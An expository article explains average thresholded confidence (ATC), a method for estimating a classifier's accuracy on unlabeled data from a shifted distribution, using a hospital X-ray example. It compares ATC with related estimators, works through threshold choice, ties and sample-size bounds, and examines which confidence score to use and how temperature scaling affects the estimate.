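# Average thresholded confidence: predicting a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data from a new distribution

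## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

Average thresholded confidence (ATC) is a method for estimating how often a trained classifier is right on unlabeled data. A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes; here, the classifiers are neural networks. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) introduced ATC in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, a paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations.

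*Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) mentions a typical use, an X-ray classifier that moves to a new hospital. Suppose the network correctly classifies 90% of a few thousand images that radiologists at hospital A labeled and that were not used in training. Hospital B would like to use the same network, but it has different scanners and patients, and its large archive of images has no labels. Radiologists could label a sample to measure the network's accuracy there, but that would cost money, and the sample would be out of date as soon as the scanners or the patients changed again.

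The person who needs the estimate has a network with fixed weights, held-out labeled examples from hospital A (the source data), and unlabeled images from hospital B (the target data). The source examples must be held out because a large network gets nearly all of its training examples right, so its accuracy on those is a poor guide to its accuracy on new images. The goal is to estimate one number, the share of B's images that the network classifies correctly. Improving the network for hospital B is a separate problem, called domain adaptation, that ATC does not address.

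One could simply assume that the 90% carries over. Guillory and colleagues measured how badly that goes for twelve kinds of network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their yardstick, which recurs throughout this literature, is the mean absolute estimation error (MAE). Over $m$ target datasets with true accuracies $a_j$ and estimates $\hat a_j$,

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} |\hat a_j - a_j| .$$

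Researchers can compute the mean absolute error (MAE) because they have labels for their target sets and withhold them only from the estimator. Reusing the source accuracy as the estimate gave an MAE of 23 percentage points on target sets that differ from ImageNet in how people collected or drew the images, and 33 points on artificially corrupted images. MAE doesn't show whether estimates were too high or too low, which matters because an estimate ten points too high is usually more dangerous than one ten points too low.

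### Confidence, calibration and temperature

For each input, a network with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into output probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}} .$$

The network predicts the class with the largest probability, and that probability is its confidence. If the logits for "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia" are 2 and 0, the network predicts pneumonia with confidence 0.88.

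Whether 0.88 deserves to count as a probability of being right is a question of calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual illustration: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration is the same demand at every level of confidence,

$$P(\text{prediction correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p \quad \text{for all } p .$$

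Modern networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their average confidence is higher than their accuracy. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, Guo and colleagues found that average confidence was close to accuracy for an old five-layer network but well above it for a far more accurate 110-layer network. This happens partly because, once a network classifies almost every training example correctly, training can still reduce the loss by raising the confidences. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, think the full explanation is more complicated, because theoretical work on simpler models shows that calibration does not steadily worsen as models grow.

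The standard fix is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by one constant $T$ before the softmax. With $T = 2$, the logits 2 and 0 become 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.88 to 0.73. A temperature above one flattens the probabilities, and a temperature below one sharpens them. The fitted $T$ minimizes the average of $-\log p_y$ over held-out labeled examples, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class after scaling. Dividing by a positive constant preserves the order of the logits, so the predicted classes and the accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear rescaling of the logits has this property. Guo and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy over 15 bins of confidence. For the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut this gap from 16.5% to 1.3%.

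If the network classifies every held-out example correctly, the best-fitting temperature $T$ approaches zero and every confidence approaches one. Mattei and Loureiro note that this most likely means the sample is too small. They also describe a variant, due to Clarté and colleagues, that chooses $T$ so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the labeled examples.

A larger limitation is that Guo and colleagues assume the examples used for fitting and those met later follow the same distribution, which does not hold at Hospital B. A network whose temperature is right for A may be overconfident at B, and refitting the temperature there would require the missing labels. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) notes that calibrated probabilities would permit reliable performance estimates after deployment, and that shifts in the data are a leading threat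 to calibration.

### Kinds of shift

"Different data" can mean several things, and it matters which. Write $x$ for the input and $y$ for its true class.

Under covariate shift, the frequencies of the inputs change while the probability of each class given the input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Hospital B might treat older patients than A, so images of frail lungs are more common there, but any particular image is just as likely to mean pneumonia as it was at A. The usual definition also requires every kind of target input to occur in the source. Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, point out that a constant $p(y \mid x)$ is little help for inputs unlike any in the source, which may well include images from an unfamiliar scanner.

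Under label shift, the class proportions change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. For example, an outbreak that raises the share of patients with pneumonia from 5% to 20% causes a label shift if pneumonia looks the same on X-rays as it did before.

In a novel subpopulation shift, the target data contain subtypes of a class that were absent from training. For example, a network that learned the class "dog" from terriers and spaniels might be tested on huskies. The BREEDS benchmark, which Garg and colleagues use heavily, creates such shifts by merging ImageNet's classes into broader ones and putting different members of each broad class into the source and the target.

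Unlabeled target images alone are not enough to tell which of these has happened, because the same images can be compatible with two different accuracies. Garg and colleagues prove that, as a result, no estimator, including ATC, can be right under every shift.

### Averaging the confidence

The obvious estimator takes the confidences at face value. Average confidence (AC), which *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) credits to Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the mean confidence over the $n$ target examples:

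$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k \, p_k(x_i) .$$

If the network is perfectly calibrated on the target, AC is exact, apart from sampling noise. For example, 80% of the examples with confidence 0.8 are correct, as are 60% of those with confidence 0.6, so mean confidence over all the levels equals accuracy. AC is also exact without perfect calibration if overconfidence on some examples cancels underconfidence on others, so that mean confidence equals accuracy over the whole target set.

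When mean confidence differs from accuracy, AC is wrong by the difference. If the mean confidence on B's images is 0.85 and the network gets 70% of them right, AC gives 85%, which is 15 points too high. Lu and colleagues define miscalibration as the size of this gap, so "AC fails when the model is miscalibrated" is true by definition. They also explain why AC's errors tend to be overestimates. One minus the confidence measures the distance from the output probabilities to the class the network picked, rather than to the true class, and no other class is nearer.

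Mean confidence estimates accuracy, so the corresponding estimate of error is one minus the mean confidence, as Lu and colleagues write it. In the original ATC paper, Garg and colleagues mistakenly give mean confidence itself as the estimate of error.

AC is crude but useful. In the ImageNet experiments of Guillory and colleagues, its MAE on the natural shifts was 9.2 points, compared with 23 points for assuming no change in accuracy. It also beat most of the more elaborate methods tested, which used regression to predict accuracy from the distance between source and target. AC's estimates were within 5 points of the true accuracy on some sets of ordinary photographs, but its errors were much larger on sketches and artistic renditions.

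Guillory and colleagues improved on it by looking at the change in confidence instead of the level. Their difference of confidences (DoC) starts from the known source accuracy and adds whatever mean confidence has gained or lost on the way to the target:

$$\text{DoC} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{source}} + \big(\text{mean confidence}_{\text{target}} - \text{mean confidence}_{\text{source}}\big) .$$

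Suppose mean confidence at hospital A was 0.94, four points above the accuracy of 90%. At B it is 0.85, so DoC gives 90 − 9 = 81%. This is closer to the true 70% than AC's 85%, but still 11 points too high, because DoC corrects only for the four points of overconfidence seen at A, not for the additional eleven at B. DoC is exact when the network is overconfident by the same amount at both hospitals. If someone has already set the temperature so that mean confidence equals accuracy on the source data, DoC and AC give the same estimate.

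Guillory and colleagues call the formula above DoC-Feat, but later comparisons, including that of Garg and colleagues, call it DoC. It had an MAE of 7.2 points on the natural shifts. Guillory and colleagues use the name DoC only for a version that feeds the difference into a regression fitted on corrupted images with known labels, which lowered the MAE to 5.0 points. The formula printed in the ATC paper needs correcting here too, because it adds the change in confidence to the source error, so a fall in confidence would lower the estimated error. The change should be subtracted.

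Two other baselines appear repeatedly in the comparisons. Generalized disagreement equality (GDE), from Jiang and colleagues, trains two networks on the same data with different random choices and estimates error as the share of target examples on which they disagree. Importance re-weighting computes a weighted error on the labeled source examples, giving more weight to those that resemble common target examples and less to those that resemble rare ones.

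### From a fixed threshold to a fitted one

The methods above average the classifier's confidence, but confidence can also be used to sort predictions into correct and wrong. Deng and Zheng (2020), in *Are Labels Always Necessary for Classifier Accuracy Evaluation?*, tried the simplest version. They chose a threshold, counted every prediction with confidence above it as correct and every other prediction as wrong, and estimated accuracy as the share counted as correct. This will often misjudge individual predictions, but the estimate can still be right if as many wrong predictions fall above the threshold as correct ones fall below it.

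They tried thresholds of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 on two tasks. In the first, a small network trained on handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset was tested on house numbers (SVHN) and postal digits (USPS). In the second, a network trained on the COCO dataset to recognize 12 classes of everyday objects was tested on photographs from three other datasets. The estimates below are in percent.

| | SVHN | USPS | Pascal | Caltech | ImageNet |
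|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 25.5 | 64.1 | 86.1 | 93.4 | 88.8 |
| Threshold 0.7 | 10.1 | 43.6 | 88.3 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Threshold 0.8 | 8.0 | 37.2 | 84.3 | 90.8 | 86.5 |
| Threshold 0.9 | 7.0 | 32.9 | 78.6 | 87.7 | 81.3 |

On the photographs, a threshold of 0.7 did very well, better even than Deng and Zheng's proposed neural-network regression, which needed a thousand synthetic datasets for training. On the digits, every threshold was far too strict. Deng and Zheng concluded that the method was too sensitive to be reliable, and that picking the best threshold was infeasible because the target has no labels and keeps changing. They wrote that it would be interesting to remove this drawback, but did not pursue this.

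For all three sets of photographs, the threshold that would have given the true accuracy is about 0.7 or slightly higher, even though the collections differ. For both sets of digits, it is below 0.7. Five datasets are very weak evidence, but we would expect this pattern if a suitable threshold depended more on the network and its task than on the particular target. If so, labels from the source might be enough to find the threshold.

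Garg and colleagues took this step, encouraged by earlier work that had used low confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs. They set the threshold so that the share of held-out source examples whose score reaches it equals the network's accuracy on those examples. They then estimate accuracy on the target data as the share of target examples whose score reaches the same threshold.

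## Setting the threshold and computing the estimate

Garg and colleagues write the rule in terms of error instead of accuracy. Let $s(x)$ be the confidence score for input $x$, for example the largest output probability, and let $\mathbb{I}[\cdot]$ equal 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 when it is false. The threshold is the number $t$ that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{source}}\big[\mathbb{I}[s(x) < t]\big] = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim \text{source}}\big[\mathbb{I}[\arg\max_k p_k(x) \neq y]\big] . \tag{1}$$

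On the left is the share of source examples that score below $t$, and on the right is the network's error rate on the source. The same $t$ then gives the estimated error on the target,

$$\text{estimated error}_{\text{target}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{target}}\big[\mathbb{I}[s(x) < t]\big] , \tag{2}$$

and the estimated accuracy is one minus this.

The source labels affect equation 1 only through the error rate, so $t$ is a percentile of the source scores. If the network misclassifies 10% of hospital A's images, $t$ is the tenth percentile of their scores. ATC then estimates the accuracy at hospital B as the share of B's images that score above $t$.

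A different threshold would satisfy equation 1 on the target distribution, but finding it would require target labels. ATC uses the source threshold instead, and the error in its estimate equals the share of target examples that score between the two thresholds.

### The steps of the calculation

With real data, averages over samples replace the expectations:

1. Run the network on $n$ held-out source examples. For each one, record the score and whether the prediction was right.
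2. Count the errors. Call this number $W$.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Place $t$ above the $W$-th lowest score and no higher than the next one, so that exactly $W$ examples fall below it.
5. Run the network on the target examples and report the share whose score is at least $t$.

The method requires one forward pass per example, one sort and one count. Sorting 50,000 scores takes a few milliseconds on an ordinary computer, so almost all of the time is spent running the network, which hospital B would do anyway.

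Once $t$ is known, ATC no longer needs the source data. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, point out that methods based on the distance between two datasets need either the labeled source data for every new estimate or a separate regression model. With ATC, hospital A could send hospital B the network and $t$ without sharing its patients' images.

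### A worked example

Suppose the source sample has only ten examples, with these confidences and with R for a right prediction and W for a wrong one:

| Score | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | R | R | W | R | R | R | R | W | R | W |

Seven of the ten predictions are right, so the accuracy is 70% and there are three errors. The three lowest scores are 0.55, 0.65 and 0.70. The threshold therefore lies between 0.70 and 0.80, and the midpoint, 0.75, is a natural choice.

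The ten target examples have scores 0.98, 0.96, 0.93, 0.88, 0.78, 0.72, 0.68, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.52. Five of them reach 0.75, so ATC estimates an accuracy of 50%.

The two averaging methods give higher estimates on the same data. Mean confidence on the target is 0.763, so AC gives 76.3%. Mean confidence on the source is 0.828, so DoC gives 70 + (76.3 − 82.8) = 63.5%. Without target labels, we can't tell which estimate is closest to the truth, but we can see why they differ. If one of the ten target scores drops from 0.80 to 0.72, the mean drops by 0.008, so AC and DoC fall by 0.8 points. ATC falls by ten points because the score has crossed the threshold. If a score drops from 0.99 to 0.80, AC and DoC fall by 1.9 points and ATC doesn't change.

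Li and colleagues describe these methods as versions of one procedure. Each adjusts the confidences until their mean on the source equals the source accuracy, then applies the same adjustment to the target and takes the mean there. DoC subtracts a constant, here 0.128, from every confidence. ATC replaces confidences above the threshold with 1 and those below it with 0. These zeros and ones are useless as probabilities for individual images, but their mean still estimates accuracy.

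### Errors that cancel

At a threshold of 0.75, ATC counts the source example at 0.95 as correct, although the prediction was wrong, and the one at 0.65 as wrong, although the prediction was right. The two mistakes cancel, so the total is seven correct predictions in ten.

This is always how the rule works. ATC's count consists of the correct predictions above the threshold plus the errors above the threshold. The true count consists of the correct predictions above the threshold plus the correct predictions below it. Subtracting one from the other gives, for any dataset of $n$ examples,

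$$\text{estimated accuracy} - \text{true accuracy} = \frac{\text{errors above } t \;-\; \text{correct predictions below } t}{n} .$$

Equation 1 makes the right-hand side zero on the source. Equivalently, Garg and colleagues describe ATC as a second classifier that labels each prediction correct or incorrect and makes its two kinds of mistake equally often on the source. On the target, the estimate is too high if errors above the threshold outnumber correct predictions below it, and too low if there are fewer of them.

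So ATC can estimate overall accuracy well and still misjudge individual examples. It judges eight of the ten source examples correctly, only one more than if it had called every prediction correct. The threshold is therefore unlikely to help much in choosing which of hospital B's X-rays to send back to a radiologist.

For the same reason, a perfect match on the source is no evidence that the score is useful. Suppose $s(x)$ were a random number unrelated to the image. We could still set $t$ so that 30% of the source examples fell below it, and ATC would reproduce the source accuracy of 70% exactly. But about 30% of the examples in any target set would also fall below $t$, so ATC would predict that accuracy had not changed. ATC can detect a drop only if the score is lower for images that the network is more likely to get wrong.

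The score does not have to be a probability. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) applies the same rule to a score that combines the predictions of two models. The combined prediction is only a rough substitute for the true label, and averaging the score directly would carry its inaccuracy into the estimate. Thresholding uses only which side of the threshold the score falls on.

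### Where in the gap to put the threshold

Any threshold above 0.70 and up to 0.80 satisfies the rule on the ten source examples, but the target estimate depends on which one we pick, because two target scores, 0.72 and 0.78, lie in that range. A threshold of 0.71 gives an estimate of 60%, 0.75 gives 50% and 0.79 gives 40%.

In the ATC paper, Garg and colleagues say only that they minimize the difference between the two sides of equation 1, which does not settle the matter. Their released code does, though in an odd way. A copy of the relevant file, *ATC helper*, is on a server of the Italian National Research Council. The program goes through the source examples from the lowest score upward, counting the errors still above its current position and the correct predictions already below it. The difference between the two counts starts at $W$ and shrinks by one at every step, because a wrong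 example lowers the first count and a right example raises the second. It reaches zero at the $W$-th lowest example, whose score the program saves as the threshold.

In the worked example, the threshold is 0.70. But the function that computes the estimate counts every score at or above the threshold, so it includes the example at 0.70, which the search had treated as below the threshold. On the source data, the program returns 80%, although the accuracy is 70%. On the target data, it returns 60%.

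Maaz, Qiao and colleagues (2023), in *On Orderings of Probability Vectors and Unsupervised Performance Estimation*, also choose the threshold from the source scores, but count only scores strictly below it as errors, which puts the threshold at the top of the gap. Li and colleagues count scores strictly above the threshold as correct and look for the best value with Nelder–Mead, a general-purpose search that compares trial points. Since every value in the gap fits the source equally well, the search may stop anywhere in it.

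| Version | Threshold | Accuracy returned for the source | Estimate for the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| *ATC helper* | 0.70 | 80% | 60% |
| Midpoint of the gap | 0.75 | 70% | 50% |
| Maaz and colleagues | 0.80 | 70% | 40% |
| Li and colleagues | from 0.70 to just under 0.80 | 70% | 40%, 50% or 60% |

Replacing "greater than or equal to" with "greater than" in *ATC helper* would correct the source figure, but the target estimate would still be 60%, because the threshold would still be at the bottom of the gap. A threshold there always gives the highest estimate of any in the gap, and overestimating accuracy is the worse error when someone is deciding whether to trust a network.

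The twenty-point spread comes from the tiny sample. With 10,000 source examples, the mistake in *ATC helper* shifts the source figure by 0.01 points unless several examples share the threshold score, and the gap between neighboring scores is usually so narrow that few target examples lie in it. This is easy to check by computing the estimate at both ends of the gap. If the two estimates differ noticeably, the source sample is too small to determine the threshold precisely, and the range shows that uncertainty better than either number alone.

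Maaz and colleagues prove that the estimate depends only on the order of the scores, so squaring every score, for example, leaves it unchanged. Their proof relies on the threshold being one of the source scores. If the threshold is instead the midpoint between two source scores, squaring can change the estimate, because the midpoint of two squared scores is not the square of their midpoint. This matters only when a target score lies between those two source scores.

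In the released code, the threshold function's "labels" argument must contain a 1 for each correct prediction and a 0 for each wrong one, as in the example from Garg and colleagues. If it is given class labels instead, the function treats every example of class 0 as an error and raises no warning. Despite its name, the "get_entropy" function returns negative entropy, which is what ATC needs. Substituting ordinary entropy would reverse the ranking.

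Maaz and colleagues state their formula for any performance measure between 0 and 1, but it works for error and not for accuracy. If source accuracy is 70%, using accuracy in the formula would put 70% of the source examples below the threshold, and the estimated target accuracy would rise as the network became less confident on the target.

### What the source sample guarantees

Garg and colleagues prove one result about the threshold that requires no assumptions about the network. If $n$ source examples determine $t$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the draw of those examples, the share of the whole source distribution below $t$ exceeds the true source error rate by at most

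$$2\sqrt{\frac{\log(4/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The proof combines two standard inequalities. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the sample error rate can be from the true error rate. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality limits, for all thresholds at once, how far the share of sample scores below a threshold can be from the true share. The bound must cover all thresholds because ATC chooses $t$ from the same sample. Each inequality gives a bound of $\sqrt{\log(4/\delta)/(2n)}$ and fails with probability at most $\delta/2$. The share below $t$ and the error rate are equal in the sample by construction, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ their true values differ by at most the sum of the two bounds.

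As printed, the proposition limits only how far ATC can overestimate the error, which is the harmless direction. The proof covers both directions, so the same bound also applies to overestimates of accuracy.

For 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), the bound is 9.4 percentage points with 1,000 source examples and 3.0 points with 10,000. Reducing it to one point would take about 88,000 examples. With the ten examples above, the bound is 94 points, which is too loose to be useful.

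These are worst-case figures, and the usual gap is much smaller. When $n$ is large, its standard deviation is roughly $\sqrt{q/n}$, where $q$ is the share of source examples that the threshold puts on the wrong side. With $q = 0.2$, as in the worked example, and $n = 1{,}000$, the standard deviation is about 1.4 percentage points.

The result mainly shows that choosing the threshold from a sample does not cause a large error. ATC is not needed to estimate accuracy on the source, because the labels already give an estimate, which Hoeffding's inequality alone guarantees to within 4.3 points at $n = 1{,}000$. The bound does not apply to the target, since both inequalities compare a sample with the distribution it came from. With a million labeled images from hospital A, we could determine A's threshold almost perfectly and still not know whether it suits hospital B.

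### Ties

The proof also assumes that exactly $W$ examples score below some threshold. Garg and colleagues justify this for the simple classifier in their theoretical analysis by noting that it gives every point a different score. Other classifiers may give several points the same score. A small decision tree has only a few possible outputs, and a program may round scores before saving them. Even a neural network can produce ties, because in the usual single-precision arithmetic a two-class network's confidence rounds to exactly 1 once one logit exceeds the other by about 17.

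Suppose the source scores of 0.80 and 0.70 had both been 0.75. A threshold at 0.75 would put two examples below it, and a threshold just above 0.75 would put four below. Neither count matches the three errors, so ATC would estimate the source accuracy as 80% or 60% when it is 70%. *ATC helper* would set the threshold at 0.75 and return 80%. It would still report a difference of zero between the two kinds of mistake, because it counts positions in the sorted list without checking whether neighboring scores are equal.

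When many examples are tied at the threshold, the discrepancy can be much larger than one example. One can check for this by applying the threshold to the source data and comparing the result with the known accuracy before using the threshold on the target. If they differ, one can count only a fraction of the tied examples as correct, chosen so that the source estimate equals the known accuracy, and use the same fraction for target examples with that score.

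### Networks that are almost always right on the source

A very accurate network causes a different problem, because the threshold depends on only a few errors. If the network gets 995 of 1,000 source images right, the threshold lies just above the fifth-lowest score. Another sample of the same size could easily contain three or eight errors by chance, which would put the threshold just above the third- or eighth-lowest score.

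This hardly matters on the source, since 99.7% and 99.2% are nearly the same accuracy. But low scores, which are rare on the source, may be common on the target. If the third-lowest source score is 0.52, the eighth-lowest is 0.73, and 12% of hospital B's images score between them, then the half-point difference in measured source accuracy changes the estimate for B by 12 points.

If the classifier makes no errors on the source examples, equation 1 requires only that none of them fall below the threshold, so any value up to the lowest source score satisfies it. If all ten predictions in the worked example had been right, a threshold of 0.55 would give a target estimate of 90%, and a threshold of 0.50 would give 100%. *ATC helper* starts with a threshold of zero and never changes it in this case. If the score is maximum confidence, every target example scores above zero and the program returns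 100%, even for images of pure noise. If the score is negative entropy, which is never above zero, the program counts only the predictions whose entropy rounds to exactly zero, so it usually returns an estimate close to 0%.

The number of source errors is therefore worth checking, as well as the number of source examples. A count of fifty errors varies by about seven, or 14%, from one sample to the next, while a count of five varies by about two, or 45%. For a network that is right 99.5% of the time, collecting fifty errors takes about 10,000 labeled images.

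## Choosing the confidence score, the calibration step and the source sample

ATC works with any score that tends to be higher for correct predictions. Garg and colleagues tried maximum confidence (ATC-MC) and negative entropy, $\sum_k p_k \log p_k$ (ATC-NE). Negative entropy is highest, at zero, when one class has all the probability, and lowest when all classes are equally likely. Unlike maximum confidence, it depends on how the network divides probability among the classes below the top one.

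ATC's estimate depends only on the order of the scores. Maaz and colleagues call two scores order-isomorphic if they rank every pair of probability vectors the same way, ties included, and prove that such scores give the same estimate. In their version of ATC, the threshold is the score of a source example with probability vector $p$. ATC picks this example by counting how many source examples score below it. The count is the same under both scores, so both pick $p$, although its numerical score may differ. A target example then scores below $p$ under one score exactly when it does under the other, so the two estimates agree.

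### Two classes

With two classes, the output probabilities are $a$ and $1-a$, where $a$ is the larger. Maximum confidence is $a$. The sum of squared probabilities (the square of the $L^2$ norm) is $2a^2 - 2a + 1$, and the $L^1$ distance from the uniform vector $(½, ½)$ is $2a - 1$. Negative entropy is $a\log a + (1-a)\log(1-a)$, and its slope, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$, is positive when $a$ is above ½. All of these scores increase with $a$ between ½ and 1, so they rank examples identically and ATC gives the same answer with each. Maaz and colleagues also include the Jensen–Shannon distance from the uniform vector. Their proof uses the formula for a different divergence, but the result still holds because the Jensen–Shannon distance also increases with $a$.

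Temperature scaling makes no difference here either. If $d$ is the gap between the two logits, then $a = 1/(1+e^{-d/T})$, which increases with $d$ at every temperature, so scaling doesn't change the order of the examples. On CivilComments, where the task is to detect toxic online comments, Garg and colleagues report a single MAE of 7.14 points for both scores, before and after scaling. AC averages the confidences themselves, and scaling lowered its error on the same data from 16.76 to 11.03.

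### Three or more classes

Suppose a network assigns one X-ray the probabilities (0.60, 0.20, 0.20) and another (0.55, 0.44, 0.01). Maximum confidence ranks the first higher (0.60 against 0.55), but negative entropy ranks the second higher (−0.74 against −0.95) because one of its classes has almost no probability. The $L^2$ norm also ranks the second higher. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom, 2026) proves that such reversals exist for any number of classes above two.

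It is not obvious whether maximum confidence or entropy ranks predictions better. *Useful Confidence Measures* (Yona, Feder and Laish, 2022) compares two predictions in a ten-class task. Both give the top class 0.9, but the first gives the remaining 0.1 to a single class and the second spreads it over all nine. The paper suggests that we might expect more confidence in the first, since it leaves only one alternative. But if the probabilities were fully calibrated, both predictions would be right 90% of the time, and maximum confidence would already be the ideal score. Entropy can improve on it only when the probabilities are wrong in some way that the other classes help to reveal, which may well happen under a distribution shift.

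Two confidence scores that rank examples differently give different ATC estimates only if some target examples fall above one score's threshold and below the other's. On the source data, both scores put the same number of examples below their thresholds, so the number that only the first score puts above its threshold equals the number that only the second does. On the target data, these numbers can differ. The first score's estimate minus the second's equals the share of target examples that only the first puts above its threshold, minus the share that only the second does.

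Maaz and colleagues tested whether six scores differ in practice. They fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, on three text datasets: Emotion (tweets with 6 emotions), TweetEval (tweets with 20 emojis) and Banking77 (customer queries with 77 intents). They trained a separate model on the first two classes of each dataset, then the first three, and so on, and resampled the source examples 1,000 times for each model. With two classes, all six scores gave identical results in every run, as the theory requires. The table gives the mean absolute error, in percentage points, for the models trained on all the classes.

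| Dataset | Classes | ATC-MC | ATC-NE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 6 | 1.33 | 1.26 |
| TweetEval | 20 | 0.91 | 1.24 |
| Banking77 | 77 | 1.86 | 4.12 |

An analysis of variance, which tests whether average errors differ by more than chance, found no significant differences between the scores on Emotion, but it did for nearly every pair on TweetEval and Banking77. Maaz and colleagues put the size of these differences at about $10^{-1}$, meaning tenths of a percentage point. Averaged over all the class counts of Banking77, for example, ATC-NE's error was about 0.75 points higher than ATC-MC's. At individual class counts, the gaps were larger and went in both directions. With five classes, ATC-MC was off by 16.33 points and ATC-NE by 9.92. The significance tests mean little, since the 532,000 results for Banking77 come from resampling the source data of only 76 models.

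Maaz and colleagues conclude that maximum confidence is the best choice, mainly because it is the fastest to compute. They acknowledge that the time saved is negligible compared with the time it takes to run the network. A bigger problem is that their source and target examples came from the same dataset, with no deliberate shift between them. Even a score unrelated to correctness could do well in that setting, so these experiments can't show which score best tracks a drop in accuracy.

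Garg and colleagues did test under distribution shift and found larger gaps. Without temperature scaling, ATC-NE had the lower MAE in all 19 of their comparisons with more than two classes. After scaling, it had the lower MAE in 12 of them, by as much as 3.7 points on one set of unseen subpopulations (10.57 against 14.30). Its MAE was 2.4 points higher on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

Better calibration does not explain this advantage. On Amazon reviews by new reviewers, Yona and colleagues found that an entropy-based confidence had a calibration error of 2.7 points, compared with 10.7 for maximum confidence. Garg and colleagues used the same kind of model on the same benchmark, and their two versions of ATC differed by only 0.05 points. The two scores had very different values, but ATC uses only the order in which each score ranks the examples.

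### Scores computed from the logits

Li and colleagues tested two more scores, Doctor and energy. They define Doctor as $1 - 1/\sum_k p_k^2$, so it ranks examples exactly as the $L^2$ norm does for any number of classes. Energy is $T\log\sum_k e^{z_k/T}$. Adding the same constant to every logit changes the energy but not the probabilities, so the two-class equivalence doesn't apply to energy.

Their medical tasks include segmentation, where a network assigns a class to each pixel of a scan. For segmentation, ATC estimates the F1 score, which measures the overlap between the predicted and true regions. In the two-class tasks, maximum confidence, entropy and Doctor gave identical average errors. Energy did much worse, with an error of 21.1 points against 5.2 for the other three on prostate scans from other institutions, and 54.0 against 40.5 on brain lesions from other scanners.

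Energy had the lowest ATC error of the four scores on skin lesions (4.9 points, against 8.3 for maximum confidence) and on a version of CIFAR-100 with very unequal class sizes (3.3 against 4.2). Its failures in segmentation disappear when each class has its own threshold, as Li and colleagues propose. A single energy threshold probably works badly there because the easy background pixels vastly outnumber the rest. Still, energy is hard to recommend without labels to check it, because its error can be the lowest of the four or four times as high as the others'.

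### What temperature scaling changes

With three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how examples rank by confidence. Suppose one image has logits (2, 0, −10) and another has (3, 0, 0). The first has one class with a logit close to the highest, and the second has two that are further below it.

| | Confidence at $T = 1$ | Confidence at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Logits (2, 0, −10) | 0.88 | 0.73 |
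| Logits (3, 0, 0) | 0.91 | 0.69 |

Raising the temperature gives more weight to classes whose logits are far below the largest, which lowers the second image's confidence more because it has two such classes. Maximum confidence ranks images by the gap between the two largest logits at very low temperatures, and by how far the largest logit exceeds the average logit at very high ones. Scaling doesn't change the source accuracy, so it affects ATC only by changing how the images are ranked.

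Nothing in the fitting of $T$ aims at a better order for ATC, so any improvement is a side effect. Here are some of the MAEs that Garg and colleagues measured before and after scaling, in percentage points:

| Target data | ATC-MC before | ATC-MC after | ATC-NE before | ATC-NE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 3.88 | 2.17 | 2.06 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, corruptions | 3.34 | 2.53 | 2.61 | 4.89 |
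| ImageNet, 200 classes, corruptions | 5.93 | 3.09 | 5.00 | 2.68 |
| CIFAR-100, corruptions | 5.50 | 4.75 | 4.72 | 4.94 |
| Digits, trained on MNIST | 5.02 | 2.40 | 3.14 | 3.50 |
| ENTITY-13, unseen subpopulations | 13.58 | 10.28 | 12.25 | 6.63 |

Scaling reduced the error of ATC-MC in all 19 comparisons with more than two classes. It reduced the error of ATC-NE in 13 and raised it in six, usually by less than half a point. The exception is ImageNet with corruptions, where the error rose from 2.61 to 4.89. Garg and colleagues don't explain this increase, which is puzzling because scaling nearly halved the error on corrupted images from 200 of the same classes. The full set of 1,000 classes may be the cause, though no experiment has tested this. Entropy is sensitive to small probabilities spread over many classes, and a higher temperature increases those probabilities.

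Li and colleagues instead choose $T$ so that the mean score on the source equals the source accuracy. With this $T$, scaling reduced ATC-MC's error from 8.3 to 6.9 points on skin lesions and from 4.2 to 2.7 on the unequal CIFAR-100, but raised it from 4.1 to 5.0 on a similarly unequal CIFAR-10. With energy as the score, scaling raised the error on all three datasets.

If we use temperature scaling, we must fit $T$ first, then find the threshold from the scaled source scores and apply the same $T$ to the target. If scaling lowers every confidence, a threshold of 0.75 found from unscaled scores will be too high for the scaled ones.

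### The source sample

Training examples are unsuitable for setting the threshold because the network is unusually accurate and confident on them. The threshold would therefore fall at an extreme percentile of unrepresentative scores. If hospital A has several X-rays of some patients, it should also keep all of each patient's images in the same part of the split. Otherwise, the network may recognize a held-out image because it was trained on a nearly identical one.

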